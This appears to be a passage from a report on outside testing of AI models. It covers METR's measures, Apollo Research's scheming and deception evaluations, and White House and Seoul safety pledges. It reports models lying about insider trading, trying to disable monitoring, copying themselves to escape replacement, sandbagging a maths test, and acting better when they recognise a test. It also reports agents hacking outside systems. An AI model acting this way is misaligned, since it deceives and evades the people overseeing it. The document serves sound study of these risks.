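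A company policy of this kind gives the tests consequences, which ARC Evals' work on GPT-4 did not clearly have. But the company chooses the threshold and can run the tests itself. In 2024 Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the extreme-risks paper, and her colleagues evaluated Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation. Developers were now examining their own models for the kind of capability ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4, and they could do so with or without an outside evaluator.

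### METR and its later measures

ARC Evals became METR in December 2023, a separate organisation named for its evaluation work. The affiliations in the report by Kinniment and colleagues reflect the separation, with twelve of the thirteen authors listed under "METR (Formerly ARC Evals)" and Christiano under the Alignment Research Center.

METR has since replaced its dozen tasks, each marked complete or incomplete, with a continuous measure called the "time horizon". Introduced in March 2025, it is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the estimates come from over a hundred software tasks, each run six times, and that staff check the runs for cheating. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might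 struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because METR usually pays skilled people to do them first.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to judge whether a research idea is good, whereas a computer can check whether a program works. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

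## Testing for deception: Apollo Research

ARC Evals tested what GPT-4 could do partly because it distrusted tests of what a model would choose to do. Researchers call a model's tendencies to act in certain ways its propensities. A model that can write a phishing email may never send one unasked, while a less capable model may lie whenever lying would help it finish a task. Once models can do serious harm, someone has to test their propensities. Apollo Research began with deception, which is especially hard to test because a model that deceives well looks like an honest one.

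### The insider-trading demonstration

Apollo started work in London in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. In its founding statement, Apollo Research (2023) described the danger as a model that seems aligned but isn't, and that hides this from the people overseeing it. The team argued that many catastrophic scenarios depend on such deception, and that a good way to detect it would give developers evidence before they deployed a model. Apollo planned to act as an outside auditor for the leading AI companies, and it also wanted to show lawmakers actual failures.

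That November, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Apollo presented a test in which GPT-4 acted as an automated trader named "Alpha" at a fictional firm, WhiteStone Inc., as Fortune (2023) reported. Simulated employees told the model that the firm was struggling and needed good results. They also gave it a tip about a coming merger and warned that trading on such information is illegal. The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip. After another message about the firm's finances, it decided that doing nothing was the bigger risk and bought the shares. When asked, it denied having used inside information.

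In the TaskRabbit test, ARC Evals had given GPT-4 the goal of gaining power, and the model lied while pursuing it. In Apollo's test, nobody told the model to lie or break the law, and the pressure came from messages like those an employee might receive. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, the researchers said the behaviour was consistent when they repeated the test. But Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that the team had needed to search for such a scenario, that models wouldn't act this way in most situations, and that the deception was "more of an accident" than a plot. The test showed that a model could deceive its users without being told to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

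Officials were likely to notice the result because members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented it, GPT-4 was already on the market, and insider trading is a crime that financial regulators know well. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to the work in a speech, and UK AISI hired Apollo to develop deception evaluations, as Apollo recounted a year after its founding. OpenAI seems to have been less impressed. Hobbhahn told the BBC that Apollo had shared the findings with the company and that they were "not a huge update" for it.

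### How a scheming test works

Apollo's later work concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that openly refuses an instruction because it has other aims may be misaligned, but it isn't scheming.

Apollo's first tests for a system card mostly measured ability. In August 2024 it tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks to find out whether the model understood its own situation and other people's beliefs well enough to scheme. GPT-4o reasoned well about others' beliefs when answering questions, but did poorly when it had to apply that reasoning as an agent. Apollo concluded that the model was probably incapable of catastrophic scheming, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's page listing its contributions to system cards.

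In December 2024 Apollo published tests in which models could choose to scheme. OpenAI (2024) explains the design in its system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Each model tested gets a task to carry out on a simulated computer, a goal, and usually an instruction to pursue the goal strongly. As it works, it finds clear evidence that its developer or user wants something else. It can then change its goal to match, pursue its original goal openly, or pursue it in secret. Apollo designs the situation so that secrecy is the best way to achieve the original goal.

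This is "in-context" scheming, because the model learns both its goal and the conflict from the material in its context. The tests show what a model does when someone gives it a goal that conflicts with its developer's, so they can't show that training has given it a hidden goal of its own.

In one scenario that TIME described, Apollo told a model to advance renewable energy and said that nothing else mattered. Company files then showed that the company wanted to keep making money from its existing energy business and planned to replace the model. Models tried to copy themselves to another server in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model. None could actually do so, because Apollo never had the models' files.

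Apollo tested six models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. It found that several could scheme when strongly pushed towards a goal, but only o1 did so at least once in every scenario. GPT-4o was generally the least prone to scheming, according to *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*. In the results OpenAI published, GPT-4o never tried to disable oversight, copy itself or secretly alter data.

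When told to pursue its goal strongly, o1 tried to disable what it took to be a monitoring system in 5% of runs, tried to copy itself over its replacement in 2%, and secretly altered data to suit its goal in 19%. Without that instruction, the rates fell to below 1%, zero and 6% respectively. According to OpenAI, when Apollo asked o1 what it had done, the model denied it or made up an explanation in 99% of cases. TIME reported that o1 confessed about 20% of the time, while Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus confessed over 80% of the time.

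One finding also cast doubt on tests of dangerous capabilities. Apollo gave models a maths test after letting them discover that their developers would remove their mathematical abilities if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99% to 34%, an example of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. ARC Evals had assumed that a model that failed an easy task, even with help, probably lacked the ability. If a model can fail on purpose, evaluators need to know how likely it is to do so before they can trust a test of its abilities.

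Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told TIME that the results were the closest thing to a "smoking gun" he had seen. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought results of this kind were fragile and could change with small changes to the prompt. In his experience they were often wrong by 50% but usually not by 90%. His view seems about right for the percentages, which are better evidence about the scenarios than about how often o1 would deceive a customer. Apollo Research later acknowledged another weakness in its tests, which make it hard to separate a model's ability to scheme from its tendency to scheme. A model that never schemes may be honest, or it may not have worked out that scheming would help.

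OpenAI published Apollo's results in the o1 system card on 5 December 2024, the day it released the model. In the card, Apollo said o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe because the model was not capable enough as an agent, but cautioned that its tests were not designed to measure that risk. It also recommended that anyone using such models for high-stakes work, like automated AI research, monitor the models' reasoning for scheming. The results had no obvious place in OpenAI's decision to release o1, because its Preparedness Framework then covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and had no separate category for scheming. OpenAI added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories in April 2025.

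### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo helped OpenAI try to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two teams measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

They then trained o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and told the model to report any violations, or to refuse the task and tell a human if it could not follow them. The teams tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%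 for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

The thirtyfold drop could also mean that the models had learned to hide their scheming better. After the training, the models more often wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these statements and decreased when they inserted them. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models identifying the situation as a test.

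OpenAI also tested the training on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that this figure comes from a different method and is not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. But a smaller improvement would be expected if the training worked partly by making models better at spotting tests.

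OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. Apollo also built training environments, so it helped develop the remedy as well as test it.

### Why a clean result may mean little

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make honest and scheming models produce the same results. It is not in itself a sign of bad intentions, since an honest model can also notice a test.

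Suppose an honest model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a scheming model that doesn't recognise the test passes 40% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is honest rather than scheming by about two and a half. Now suppose the scheming model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 94% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of honesty. Running the same test a thousand times won't help much if the model recognises it nearly every time.

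Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of bad behaviour less than evidence of good behaviour. If a model deceives its user in a test, the tester has learned that it can and sometimes will. Apollo mostly reported results of this kind in 2023 and 2024, so evaluation awareness mattered less. It matters much more when a developer wants to use an absence of bad behaviour as evidence that a model is safe to release.

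Apollo had seen signs of the problem in 2024. In 37% of scenarios in its o1 tests, the model pursued its developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated and its own goals when it believed it was deployed with little oversight. Later models needed less prompting to consider whether they were being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

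Testers measure this awareness in two main ways. One is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning or answers that it might be in a test, which they call verbalised awareness. The other is to show it a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. A model could do well on the second measure but rarely mention tests unprompted, so a low count is weak evidence that it can't recognise them.

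### Claude Opus 4.6

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the company found it harder to argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous ability to do AI research without human help if a model scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company still ruled it out, mainly on the basis of qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. Evidence about how the model tended to behave therefore mattered more than it had for GPT-4.

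Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments and that these would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6."

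Apollo could truthfully have written only that it had found no egregious misalignment, but many readers would have taken that as approval. By declining, it prevented Anthropic from using Apollo's name to vouch for the model. Anthropic still launched the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

UK AISI also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and did report results. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its predecessors Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. UK AISI warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results and that a model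 might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident of not getting caught.

Counts of verbalised awareness depend heavily on the test. Apollo saw a lot of it and UK AISI saw very little, but they used different scenarios, and UK AISI had worked on making its simulated environment more realistic.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much the awareness mattered by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and repeating some of its own evaluations. It concluded that awareness might be modestly reducing concerning behaviour, but believed that even a much less aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than the tests had shown and substantially better than the older Opus 4.1. This is more informative than another test that finds no problems, because it addresses the possibility that the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. But it is Anthropic's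 judgement of its own model, and Apollo had not endorsed it.

Five days after the launch, Anthropic published a separate *Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, according to METR's (2026) review. One reason the report gave was that the model was not reliable enough at complex tasks. Anthropic was again relying on the model's lack of ability, this time to fool its testers, and this argument too will get weaker as models improve.

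### What testers and developers propose

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI found that its improved set-up mostly stopped models from recognising the simulated environment, but the models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work by the task itself, at least when asked. Part of this problem may be unavoidable, because a test of whether a model will sabotage research has to give it a chance to do so, and ordinary work seldom offers such a clear one.

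Apollo wants to monitor models in real use and base its tests on what it sees. It is also studying whether testers can insert false beliefs into a model so that it thinks a test is real, and whether they can intervene on the model's internal workings, which requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. In *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), Apollo expects these methods to keep evaluations useful for longer but doubts that any will work indefinitely.

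OpenAI emphasises the chain of thought, which let its researchers notice that models were thinking about tests, and urges developers to keep it readable. If developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it may learn to leave out its real reasons, and evaluators would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed during training as well as the finished model. A finished model that schemes can escape detection if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict its behavior in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might be less careful, or its reasoning might be easier to follow. Evaluators could test these checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs.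 The developer's response matters because repeatedly training away suspicious reasoning may produce a model whose reasoning looks harmless but isn't.

These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The main obstacle is that they require access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Developers have little reason to grant that access until outsiders have good methods, which are hard to develop without it. Apollo suggests beginning with old training runs or small portions of data. It also admits that scheming might emerge without being detectable at any point in training, in which case this approach would fail too.

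### A second outside tester

Apollo extended outside testing to deception, a different question from METR's. The o1 system card includes results from both. METR found that o1, with some adjustments to its scaffolding, performed about as well on a set of practical tasks as humans who had two hours for each attempt. Apollo found that the model would sometimes deceive people to achieve a goal. Apollo thought this was unlikely to be catastrophic, but that judgment depended on o1's limited abilities as an agent, which were closer to what METR tested, so a developer needed both kinds of testing to support it.

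Apollo's list of system cards that include its findings had 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026, some covering two models. Twelve were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Most of the findings were about how a model compared with earlier ones, but in 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4.

In January 2026, Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated social purpose but can take investment. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. Apollo reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

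As the number of testers grew, it became more likely that one group would catch what another had missed. It also became impossible for any single group to hold up a release by withholding its assessment. When Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, the system card still contained findings from UK AISI and Andon Labs, another outside tester.

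## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

OpenAI chose to let outsiders test GPT-4 but had not promised to do the same for its next model. In July 2023, it and six other companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems. A second White House pledge followed in September 2026, the same month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made bolder promises of their own.

### What makes a pledge testable

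A company faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and no court will decide whether it kept its word, so the main deterrent is embarrassment. That works only if customers, employees, journalists or officials notice a breach and care about it, and they can notice one only if the pledge is clear about what the company has promised to do.

Four questions help to assess a company's pledge. Does the company name an act that outsiders could see it do or fail to do? Does it set a date, or tie the act to an event such as a release? Does it specify how well the act must be done? Does anyone check? A promise to "take safety seriously" meets none of these criteria, while a promise to give a particular evaluator four weeks with the company's next model before launch, and to let the evaluator announce whether it got them, meets all four.

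A testable pledge can still be weak. If a company promised to email an evaluator by Friday, anyone could check whether it did, but the email wouldn't make anyone safer. The four questions cover only whether outsiders could catch a breach, not how much the company has promised or whether the promise gives testers any leverage.

### The commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarises eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". Independent experts would do part of this testing, which was meant to guard against risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, as well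 as AI's "broader societal effects".

The commitments, which the companies took on immediately, are fairly clear that someone outside the company has to test each system by the time it is released. But the companies did not agree on how thorough the testing should be, and nobody was responsible for checking that it took place.

That left the companies to decide most of the practical questions, including which experts to use, how long to give them and what to let them see. The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and risks, but that did not commit them to publishing what the outside experts had found. Under the fact sheet's wording, a company would have kept its promise about external testing even if it had hired one security consultant for an afternoon, the day before a launch, and kept the findings to itself.

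The companies also did not say what they would do about a bad result. An expert who found something alarming a week before launch would have had no more power to delay the release than the GPT-4 red teamers had.

In September 2023 eight more companies made the same commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The wording on external testing was identical, although the new group included a chipmaker and a maker of design software, whose products raise different risks from a general-purpose chatbot. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The loose wording is easier to defend in a temporary measure, because officials could expect to fill in the details later. Researchers who later scored the companies against these pledges had to set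 their own standard.

### Did the GPT-4 test shape the wording?

OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4 testing in March 2023. Four months later, outside testing before release was the first item on the White House's list of pledges. The timing suggests that the GPT-4 testing may have influenced the pledge, but does not prove it.

According to the White House, the President and Vice President met in May 2023 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed the pledges in July. At the companies' request, the White House then held a meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices. OpenAI therefore had a good opportunity to describe how outsiders had tested GPT-4, but neither of the year's two fact sheets mentions GPT-4 or ARC Evals. That is weak evidence that the testing didn't influence the pledges, since a short public announcement would rarely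 credit its sources.

If the GPT-4 exercise was a model for this sentence in the fact sheet, the broad red team looks like a closer match than ARC Evals' test. OpenAI's fifty-odd experts had covered all the subjects the fact sheet gives as examples: biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on society. None of the examples resembles autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested for. But they are only examples in a summary, so the negotiators may have had replication in mind as well.

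The idea could also have reached the White House by other routes, such as computer security, the DALL-E 2 red team or the extreme-risks paper of May 2023. Early drafts or testimony from someone who negotiated the text could show whether the GPT-4 test in particular shaped it. The fact sheets show only that the test came first and that the company behind it took part in the pledges.

With GPT-4, OpenAI had already met the pledge's commitment to outside testing by a wide margin, so it was promising to continue. The pledge required more of any signatory that had never shown an unreleased model to outsiders.

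### The Accord of 2026

The second White House pledge followed a summer in which three AI companies disclosed safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

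On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

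The Accord has four layers, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in most detail. Each company has to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
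2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all these people and see that problems get fixed.

The Accord is much more specific than the 2023 text about how a company should organise itself. In 2023 the companies promised only that testing would happen, whereas under the Accord a board committee hears about the problems outside testers find and has to make sure that someone deals with them.

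But the task of outside experts has changed from testing AI systems, as pledged in 2023, to assessing the company's controls under the Accord. They judge those controls by what the company intended them to do. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch its agents when they try to break into other systems, and designs it to catch nine attempts in ten. If an auditor stages a hundred attempts and the monitor catches 92, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The auditor may never have to decide whether catching nine in ten is good enough for that model.

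The terms require monitoring during training and deployment, but they also no longer require the outside assessment to come before a launch. An auditor could therefore review the controls once a year while the company released several models. The signatories set no date for hiring an auditor, and the White House added a date only in December.

An auditor examines the controls and a board committee follows up, but nobody is responsible for determining whether a company has kept the Accord. The President signed it, but its terms give the government no part in enforcing it. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump also compared it to "a constitution", although courts usually enforce constitutions.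 The companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, so the firms being audited will help decide what the auditors look for.

How much the Accord adds depends partly on what the companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that they had adopted several of the practices before signing, and that these did not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An outsider paid to attack the mechanism might have found the flaw first, which is a decent argument for the third layer. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed, in Basu's summary, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is an argument for the fourth layer, because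 a board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them, although its members would still depend on the company for their seats.

The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies wrote in the Accord that each should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", so they were openly seeking legitimacy from these arrangements.

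### What Amodei and Altman promised

Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei (2026) had promised more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. In the plan's first step, every frontier company would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

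The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, though a bank doesn't choose its supervisor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

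These terms give evaluators more leverage than the Accord does. Under the Accord, an auditor's report goes to a committee of the board, with no promise to publish it. An evaluator who can publish can embarrass the company without the board's agreement. Amodei also gave the evaluators the job of checking whether the company keeps its promises, which is missing from both White House texts.

The promise does fairly well on the four questions. The act is clear and the start was immediate. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. The standard is looser, because "employee-like" could mean many things in a company where a salesperson and an engineer who trains models see very different material. The comparison with the risk-assessment teams is easier to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic's *Partnering with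 Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that the consulting firm would also supply evaluators, acknowledged that there were as yet no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Altman replied for OpenAI on X the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea. "And we will do the same", Altman wrote, with more to share soon (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman gave no date, named no evaluator and did not mention publication, so the only way to test the promise is to compare OpenAI's arrangements with Anthropic's. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for its outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Altman had not mentioned such a delay, though it is reasonable if a finding could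 help an attacker.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thought the claim about the Accord plausible, but considered Altman's promise unmet. Under the Accord, a company need only partner with an external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could keep its promise to the White House while falling short of the one its chief executive had made on X. Anthropic cited both its own pledge and the Accord when it announced METR's access.

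| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord | Amodei's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Independent experts do part of the testing | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Outside evaluators work inside the company |
| Date | Before each release | None at signing; the White House later set 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor | Immediately |
| Standard | None | Controls operate "as intended" | Same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams |
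| Who checks that the company keeps the pledge | Nobody | Nobody | The evaluators |
| What happens to the findings | No promise | They go to a board committee, which sees that problems get fixed | The evaluators can publish them |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The pledges became more specific as fewer companies made them. Fifteen signed the 2023 text, six signed the Accord, and Amodei could speak only for Anthropic. This is probably because a text that rivals sign together can't require much more than the most reluctant of them will accept.

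It also leaves the most demanding promise to one company, which can withdraw it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is weaker against evaluators who can publish unfavorable findings than against limits on the pace of development that companies agree among themselves. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and can drop them.

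Amodei seems to accept part of this. His September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November he published a second essay proposing five principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the third as embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

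## The Seoul pledges and developers outside the United States

Of the fifteen companies that signed the White House pledges of 2023, only Cohere and Stability AI had their headquarters outside the United States. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul, and sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven were based outside the United States: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in China. The other nine were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

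More companies joined after the first sixteen. The British government last added names on 7 February 2025, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the signatories, lists four later ones: Magic and Nvidia from the US, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

### What the companies promised

The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If it couldn't, the company would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. This was stronger than anything in the 2023 pledges, but each company still sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

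The wording on outside evaluation is much weaker. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the first of its eight numbered clauses, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The external results might come from independent evaluators, the company's home government or another body that the government chooses. But a company only has to consider such results, not obtain them, and it decides when considering them is appropriate. It can therefore comply with the clause even if nobody outside has tested its model.

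In the eighth clause, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company can comply by saying that no outsiders are involved, without giving a reason. Together, the two clauses commit companies to disclosing whether outsiders test their models, without committing them to outside testing.

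The companies also affirmed their commitment to "current best practices", including internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. This promise is firmer because it is not qualified by "as appropriate", and a signatory that never let outsiders test its models would arguably be breaking it. But developers usually direct external red teams themselves, and the companies did not set a minimum level of effort or specifically promise to publish the red teams' findings.

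A duty to explain could still be useful. If every company had to say publicly whether outsiders had tested its models, customers and journalists could ask those that said no to explain why, and skipping the tests might become embarrassing. The loose wording also had a practical justification in 2024, because few organisations could test for severe risks and a Korean or Emirati company might have struggled to meet a strict rule.

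The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer slightly behind the leaders could also argue that the commitments don't apply to its models.

### What the signatories outside the US did

The frameworks are the easiest part of the pledge to check, because the companies promised a public document by a set date. The table shows the nine signatories based outside the US, including the two that joined later. The entries come from METR's list as of December 2025, with later information on Mistral and Z.ai from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

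| Company | Country | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Published |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published |
| Naver | South Korea | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Published, for AI that runs on devices |
| Mistral AI | France | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | None by June 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None by December 2025 |
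| 01.AI | China | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | None by December 2025 |

Leaving aside Samsung's narrower document, three of the nine signatories outside the United States had published a framework, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories. The companies' frameworks also scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025). The median score was below 20%, and a framework combining every company's best practices would get 51%, almost triple the median.

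A framework is also only a plan, so publishing one doesn't show that anyone outside the company has tested a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for evidence of such tests up to 3 June 2026. Its index covers four developers outside the US. Mistral and Z.ai had signed in Seoul, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had not. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing for the other three.

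Signing had made no visible difference to whether outsiders tested these developers' models before release, though four companies are too few to prove much. Z.ai came close to keeping the eighth clause by stating publicly that it had not commissioned outside tests. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey and had no framework where it could have explained itself. The index leaves out the four companies that did publish frameworks, so their record on outside testing is harder to judge.

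Mistral did bring in outsiders for its next large model. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which customers could use through its servers, and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. Mistral announced that until then, "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" would red-team a version with fewer restrictions and greater cyber capabilities. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that the model was available for download by 29 October.

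This was an improvement on having no known outside testing. The testers had about three weeks and a less restricted model, which shows more of what an attacker could do. But Mistral chose the testers, so this was red teaming rather than third-party evaluation. Mistral also announced the release date for the weights before testing had finished. A bad result could still have delayed the release, but Mistral didn't say what kind of result would.

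The launch announcement also included results from an independent firm, Artificial Analysis. Mistral Large 4 ranked among the top five models on the firm's Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix security flaws in real software. In one of the index's tests, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused to do the task.

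Mistral presented this as a selling point, arguing that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it and that attackers already get around the closed models' refusals. That is a reasonable case for giving defenders access to the model. But Anthropic had cited the same kind of ability, skill at exploiting software flaws, as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners. The ranking also makes it hard for Mistral to argue that its models are too weak for the Seoul commitments to apply.

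### Testing without the developer

METR tested DeepSeek's models after their release, and DeepSeek took no part. METR could choose its own tasks and publish its findings without DeepSeek's approval, but it was too late to influence the release.

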